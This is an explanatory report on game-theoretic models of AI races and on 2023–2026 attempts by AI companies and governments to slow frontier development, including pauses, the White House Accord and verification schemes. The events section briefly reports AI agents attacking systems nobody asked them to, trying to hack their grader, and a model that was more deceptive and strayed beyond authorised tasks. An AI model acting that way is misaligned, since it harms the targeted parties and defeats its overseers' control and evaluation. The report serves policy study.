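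The rewards may also come sooner with AI than with nuclear power. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Politicians who restrict AI would take away income that companies and their investors already expect, whereas the benefits lost by restricting nuclear power were distant.

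### Engineering that makes agreement easier

None of these collections gives a success rate for restraint, because nobody knows how many technologies people might have pursued. But in Vaynman and Volpe's comparisons, the features of a technology partly determine whether rivals can reach an agreement. Engineers can change those features, which weakens the idea that engineering and coordination are separate problems, one easy and the other hard.

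The superpowers dug silos to protect their missiles, and this happened to help arms-control diplomats. Engineers could produce such effects deliberately by making military and civilian versions of a technology visibly different, or by building instruments that show inspectors only what they need to check. But the silos might have made no difference if the superpowers had not also wanted a limit. By the 1970s they had been through the Cuban missile crisis and had roughly equal forces, and both pushed them toward one.

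## Mathematical models of a race to build AI

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to work out when competing AI developers would slow down for safety. Their models show which facts that decision depends on, but do not measure what real developers stand to gain.

### Caution as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in a journal in 2016), sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team less likely to win, even though everyone's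 safety depends on the winner's precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or total safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity (*e*) both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because cutting safety then raises a team's chance of winning by less.

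Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams know nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Teams know only their own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
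| **Teams know everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds danger because teams can use it to judge when taking risks would help them win. If every team's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes little care in a close race. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. In that case, adding teams can reduce the danger, though it usually increases it. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five, because a weak team rarely beats four others.

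The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another, so no team can reward a rival's caution. The model also does not allow a disaster to be worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. Later models drop one or both of these restrictions, and some of the conclusions change.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The safety level represents the state of alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and how well institutions have prepared. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms'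 profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety.

A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Suppose that the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace themselves, developing at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any risk. If both race, profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today, where *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. A constant hazard *h* works like an addition to *r*, since it is another reason that later profits may never arrive. So

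- joint pacing is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]
- joint racing is worth 1/[*r* + *h* − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, and this simplifies to

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The actual hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 per year, racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and pacing by 5 per cent. The cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the firms prefer to pace together if racing carries an effective hazard of at least 5 per cent a year.

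However, two firms can still race even if both prefer joint pacing. A leader that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)α of its own growth while its rival keeps advancing, so it gains only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this higher cutoff is 0.15. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows down too.

| Effective hazard a year | What the firms do |
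|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | Both race. Neither would keep a promise to pace. |
| 5 to 15 per cent | Either both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Above 15 per cent | Pacing is an equilibrium, and a plan always to race is not, because a leader would do better to slow down. |

The middle range is an assurance problem. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead can pace, which means slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, pacing earns the firm 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, while racing from the start earns it 0.3448, about 1.5 per cent more. The firm therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

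In the lowest range, both firms prefer racing, so they have no collective-action problem with each other. At a constant hazard of 4 per cent a year, they would accept about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. The model leaves out people outside the two firms, who are the only ones who would have reason to object.

The highest range, which Fudenberg and Koh call "only pacing", is less reassuring than its name suggests. A firm that slows down alone reduces the risk only if it is ahead. If the firms are level, the other firm sets the frontier and the risk stays the same. Even the pacing plan fails if capability starts too far above the threshold, because safety would take so long to catch up, with the existing systems dangerous throughout, that the firms would rather race.

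Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth by holding back. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 5 to 2 per cent. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard rises over time, since they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies run models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a fixed delay before a new model earns money, creates risk or becomes visible to the rival. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival notices. The rival can then race too but cannot close the gap. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the delay is longer.

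With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 per cent, if racing carries a hazard of 6 per cent a year, pacing holds only if the delay is no longer than about one year. If the hazard is 10 per cent, the delay can be almost six years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

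In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond, and the threat of a response discourages cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous, but they modeled teams that learn how close the race is and then make a single choice. AI companies revise their plans every few months, so their situation is closer to the one Fudenberg and Koh modeled.

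Even so, faster detection does not always help. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and suspects that the other may be a fanatic who never will. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to ruin. Better monitoring can then make matters worse, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop is tempted to free ride on the rival's restraint by waiting to stop second. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

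### Whether a worse catastrophe deters racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, greater danger favours restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that people lose control of the AI. A safe victory is worth 1, but if people lose control, both states lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1.

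By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two equally matched states in a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty about the technology both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face an assurance problem, in which each should pause only if the other does. Once *C* reaches about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If the loser of a safe race still gets a payoff of 0.3, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In an uneven contest, the leader can also pause while the weaker state races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

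They argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, since open letters, opinion polls and government summits show growing concern about AI. Such concern is weak evidence for a claim about *C*, which depends on how governments weigh losing control against losing to a rival. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

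Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the catastrophe. In the model, two players decide when to deploy an AI. The first to deploy would gain nearly all the power, but a failure would ruin both. Suppose deployment carries a 20 per cent chance of ruin whoever does it, and each player expects the other to deploy anyway. Waiting then leaves the risk at 20 per cent and gives up the prize. Making ruin ten times worse would lower the expected value of both options by the same amount, so the choice would not change.

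The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about whether one player's restraint makes the world safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a state that pauses may still win and would then win safely. In Tan's model, a player that pauses has no chance of winning safely. Tan's assumption fits a late stage, when a rival is about to deploy and nothing will stop it, but it poorly describes years in which rivals can still observe and respond to each other.

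Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner of the race share the prize. Tan argues that the threat of liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because a developer cannot know beforehand that a failure would cause extinction.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025, revised in November 2026) treats a greater possible loss as a sign of a harder problem. Dasdan graded ten coordination problems on five criteria: the number and variety of actors, the harm they do one another, the incentive to defect, the collective loss and the difficulty of enforcement. A low grade counts as 10 and an extreme one as 10,000, and a problem's "Tragedy Index" is the geometric mean of its five grades. Governing transformative AI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs score 1,000 each.

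The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, and the ranking depends heavily on them. AI has three extreme grades, and lowering each by one step would reduce its score to 1,000 as well. Dasdan also acknowledges that a larger collective loss can make cooperation easier, because the parties lose more if it breaks down. The index is therefore weak evidence that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons.

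The 2026 revision adds a more useful condition, for repeated games. Suppose that two developers each get 3 a year if both are careful and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4. They agree to be careful until someone is caught cheating, and to race forever after that. If cheating is always detected, the agreement holds as long as each developer values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If only one breach in four is detected, each must value next year's payoff at least 80 per cent as much as this year's. Repetition can therefore sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, but if detection is poor, the developers must be very patient.

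### What the prize adds to the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the reasons companies have for going fast. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of becoming the commercial leader.

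Gan asks how much another month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Under a common rule that slowed all three laboratories, delay would only postpone their profits, at a cost of 0.25 per cent a month, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points, and the danger of losing the prize adds the other 7.5.

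| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Three laboratories race** | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| **A common rule delays arrival by at most a year** | 30 months | 47 per cent |
| **A common rule sets the best pace for all three** | 69 months | 6 per cent |

If only one laboratory adopts the slowest pace, the other two reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. Requiring more safety research without restricting speed also has a limited effect. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the laboratories respond by putting 75 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent.

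Publishing every discovery immediately would remove the reason to race, since nobody could get ahead. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too.

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that companies will race this fast, only that, if they do, the cost of waiting for profits explains little of their hurry.

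Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule still cut the chance to about 4 per cent, but the prize accounted on average for only 44 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 per cent in the original case. When the chance of catastrophe was set below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduced the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though a race at full speed would presumably be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

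### When the assumptions fail

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms agree on the hazard, but real developers do not. Suppose that racing carries a hazard of 8 per cent a year and the lower cutoff is 5 per cent. One firm estimates the hazard correctly, but the other puts it at 3 per cent. The second firm thinks that racing is worth the risk and can race whatever its rival does, so pacing fails. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse in which firms also stand to profit, and it gets worse as more firms join. Danger leads to restraint in these models only if every leading developer recognises it, so better evidence about risk could help cooperation as much as a treaty. Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same *C* and expect that differing beliefs would change their results.

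Most of the models have two players, and adding more usually increases the danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

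*Racing to Ruin* considers a race in which every firm sees at once when another stops, and all know that the others are rational. It shows that, however many firms there are, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point at which a lone remaining firm would stop. The last firm would stop there if the others had, and the firms can reason backwards from that. As with the irrigators Ostrom studied, whether people can see what the others are doing matters more than how many of them there are. But the argument would fail if even one developer were hidden or fanatical.

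The models also differ in how much a firm can benefit when others prevent disasters. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a follower is safer when the leader slows down, but only until the follower catches up, because a firm that overtakes its rival becomes the source of the risk. In Gan's model, each laboratory adds to the danger, so two can keep racing while the third's restraint protects them. One laboratory slowing down alone therefore achieves only 27 per cent of what a common rule setting the same pace would achieve.

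The three ranges of risk can arise without a shared disaster. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a company that develops unsafely risks only its own winnings. A company that is always unsafe against a safe rival averages 121.6 points if it survives, while two safe companies get 59 each. This gain is so large that, if companies must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, only unsafe development is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both are equilibria, and above that, only safety is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies.

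The size of a firm's own loss matters just as much. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster destroys all of both firms' profits. If each disaster cost a firm only two-fifths of its profits, a hazard of 10 per cent a year would affect its decision as much as a hazard of 4 per cent does in their model, and both firms would race if the cutoff were 5 per cent. The risk of an AI accident or misuse that mainly killed people elsewhere might give the developer even less reason to slow down.

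Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they cared about the losses to society. By their formula, a firm that gave harm to outsiders as much weight as the loss of its own future would treat a 4 per cent hazard as 8 per cent, and would prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But 8 per cent is still below the higher cutoff of 15 per cent, so two such firms could still race unless each trusted the other to slow down.

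## Attempts by AI companies and governments to slow down together, 2023–2026

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

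No company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail and that his company was not yet training GPT-5. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published. Most of the signatories had no training run to stop, whereas several biologists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA could have done the experiments themselves.

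Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to pausing for the sake of alignment research. But the letter also called on developers and governments to use the time to set up regulators, auditors, liability rules and a way of tracking large computing clusters, none of which required stronger models. In December 2026 the leading American companies were still hiring their first auditors under a White House agreement.

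### Promises to stop if the risks rose

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put in place the safeguards those models required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks over the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company would set its own limits and judge for itself whether it had reached them.

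Some companies weakened these promises as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors went ahead.

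The original pledge also gave competitors no reason to hold back, since they would have benefited from Anthropic's restraint whether or not they did the same. A promise to stop if the others stop is better suited to an assurance problem, but a company can keep it safely only if it can check whether the others have stopped. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable option to slow down, and OpenAI replied that governments must decide.

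OpenAI had a point, because nobody elected the companies, and competitors who agree to restrict their output may break antitrust law. But governments are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei wrote that within four years AI had gone from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies.

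### Rivals agree to pace the frontier

In July 2026 employees of the competing companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them had signed by September. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though not to begin one, so that the option would exist if the world needed it. One signatory added that this would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

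The companies' leaders went further in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for his change of mind since 2023. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

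His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee would have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the other large laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

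Companies in an assurance problem would say such things because each would slow down if the others did, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma might also say them, since endorsing a slowdown doesn't oblige them to slow down. The AI companies also had a political motive. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The biologists of 1974 had the same worry about Congress. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

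### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

Letting evaluators in was the easiest step to copy. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship for only a month or two. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons not to sell a model that might deceive customers.

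Anthropic announced larger steps on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company might extend it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

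The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Members of the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Each day of training delay would postpone those capabilities by between one and two hours. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

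A waiting rule would do more because it would apply repeatedly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation of AI research** (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| **Automation of nearly all white-collar work** (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
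| **Superintelligence** (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These forecasts are uncertain, and Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have described the car as slowing to 85 kilometres an hour.

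Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a delay can greatly reduce one company's lead while barely slowing the field, which is why companies are reluctant to slow down alone. Investors, however, did not seem to regard the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, although other news may have contributed.

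Outsiders also cannot easily tell how real the delay is. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a public statement if it were false. The evaluators could check, at least in principle. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access.

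### The White House Accord

The American government responded to the September appeals with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of supervision that companies should set up: monitoring of their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor to check it again, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems, which several companies' models had done that year.

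None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Garrett Hardin distrusted this kind of appeal to responsibility without sanctions. The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that they disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

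On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that control standards and board reviews have dates in January. These deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good or whether the company acts on the findings.

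Binding rules face opposition inside the government. Trump said in September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Pressure from Congress may grow in January, when the Democrats take control of the House. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has said regulating AI will be a top priority.

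*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarises five principles that Amodei has offered legislators: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also thinks the government should be able to block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A law would slow a company's American rivals at the same time, which would solve a problem that the accord leaves open.

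### The American lead over China

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

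Sacks and others argue that if American companies slow down, less scrupulous adversaries will catch up. Amodei largely accepts this. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that beyond this point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, but says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By these figures, the democracies cannot gain that much time alone unless they first lengthen their lead. Partly for this reason, Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

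Lifland thinks the world needs many years, far more than any American lead would allow, and so probably needs an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. But China could gain by dragging out the talks. If the United States had a nine-month lead and Chinese developers kept working at full speed, three months of fruitless talks would use up a third of that lead. A deadline would limit the loss but leave less time to reach an agreement.

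China would also have reasons to distrust an offer to slow down together. Suppose its developers are nine months behind and both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 18 months to reach the level American companies have already achieved. Chip restrictions would make the offer look even worse, and China might see it as a proposal to freeze its rival's advantage, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

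Amodei suggests that the two countries start with easier agreements, such as a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI like making biological weapons. They might then agree to test models before release, and only later limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he compares such a limit with the Cold War caps on missiles. It would be harder to verify than those caps, however, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show how fast a laboratory is improving its models.

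### Who would join a pause, and when it would start and end

A pause would work only if every developer close to the frontier joined it, or at least could not overtake those that did. The White House Accord covers the leading American laboratories and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use, but no Chinese company. Governments could use chip sales records to help decide who needs to join and to identify most of the possible defectors, because a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced ones.

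The participants would then need to agree on what starts a pause. Johnson describes two approaches that Amodei considered, limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research or blocking the training or deployment of more capable models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making safety progress, and he suggests that a federal standards centre could decide when to pause. Lifland prefers limits on computing power because experts cannot yet measure risk well enough to settle disputes over safeguards. A numerical limit is cruder, but developers who distrust one another can agree more easily on whether someone has exceeded it.

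A 60-day waiting period is easy to check, but Amodei's version could still lead to such disputes because it applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release its improvements in small instalments and argue that none of them was significant.

Ending a pause is as hard as starting one. The 2023 letter proposed a pause of at least six months. With a fixed end date, each company knows how much it is giving up, but the pause may end before anyone has solved the problem. Companies could also stockpile chips and ideas during the pause and then advance all at once. If the pause ends only when some condition is met, somebody must judge whether it has been met, and companies that expect to profit from resuming will want that declared early. If every participant can veto resuming, one overcautious or obstructive participant can prolong the pause indefinitely.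 A sensible compromise might be a fixed term that lapses unless most participants vote to renew it, though a country that was losing ground might refuse to be bound by a vote.

### How inspectors could check training

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on large training runs. Each advanced chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it held in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how they produced the weights, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a secret cluster. The design aims to keep developers' models and data confidential, which would ease the long-standing conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets.

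Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million chips and a forbidden run uses 10,000 of them. A randomly chosen chip then has a 1 per cent chance of being part of the run, so inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that is. This assumes that the inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has tampered with the records.

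A harder problem is that large training runs may no longer be the right thing to monitor. If Lifland's estimate is correct, a company can stop pretraining for six weeks and lose only a few days of progress, because its researchers and their AI agents keep working. Inspectors would therefore need to know how much computing power a company uses for research. But a chip running an agent that designs a better model may look much like one running an agent that writes software for a customer. AI research would then fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would struggle to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones without access to secrets.

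Someone working inside the company could tell them apart more easily. ABC News reports that the evaluators in Amodei's plan would have offices, badges and company laptops. They could read internal plans, talk to researchers and see how much computing power each project used. This access would also let rivals learn of a secret race sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. American companies might accept evaluators they all trusted, but China and the United States would be very unlikely to let each other's citizens into their leading laboratories. Counting chips and measuring computing power is more plausible between rival governments, though it reveals less.

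In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that shows how far verification might have to go. Governments in a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some research, including work that would make the treaty harder to verify. For example, if someone discovered how to train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, counting the chips in large data centres would no longer be enough. Policing such research would be much more intrusive than policing data centres, since researchers can make such discoveries almost anywhere.

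Even good verification needs to be backed by consequences for violations. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Under a voluntary scheme, an evaluator can report a violation, but a company that expects to win a very large market may accept the embarrassment.

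### Regulatory capture and the share sale

Sacks wrote in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulators to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. A company with billions in revenue can afford audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators, but their cost may ruin a small competitor. A limit on speed would also help whoever is already ahead.

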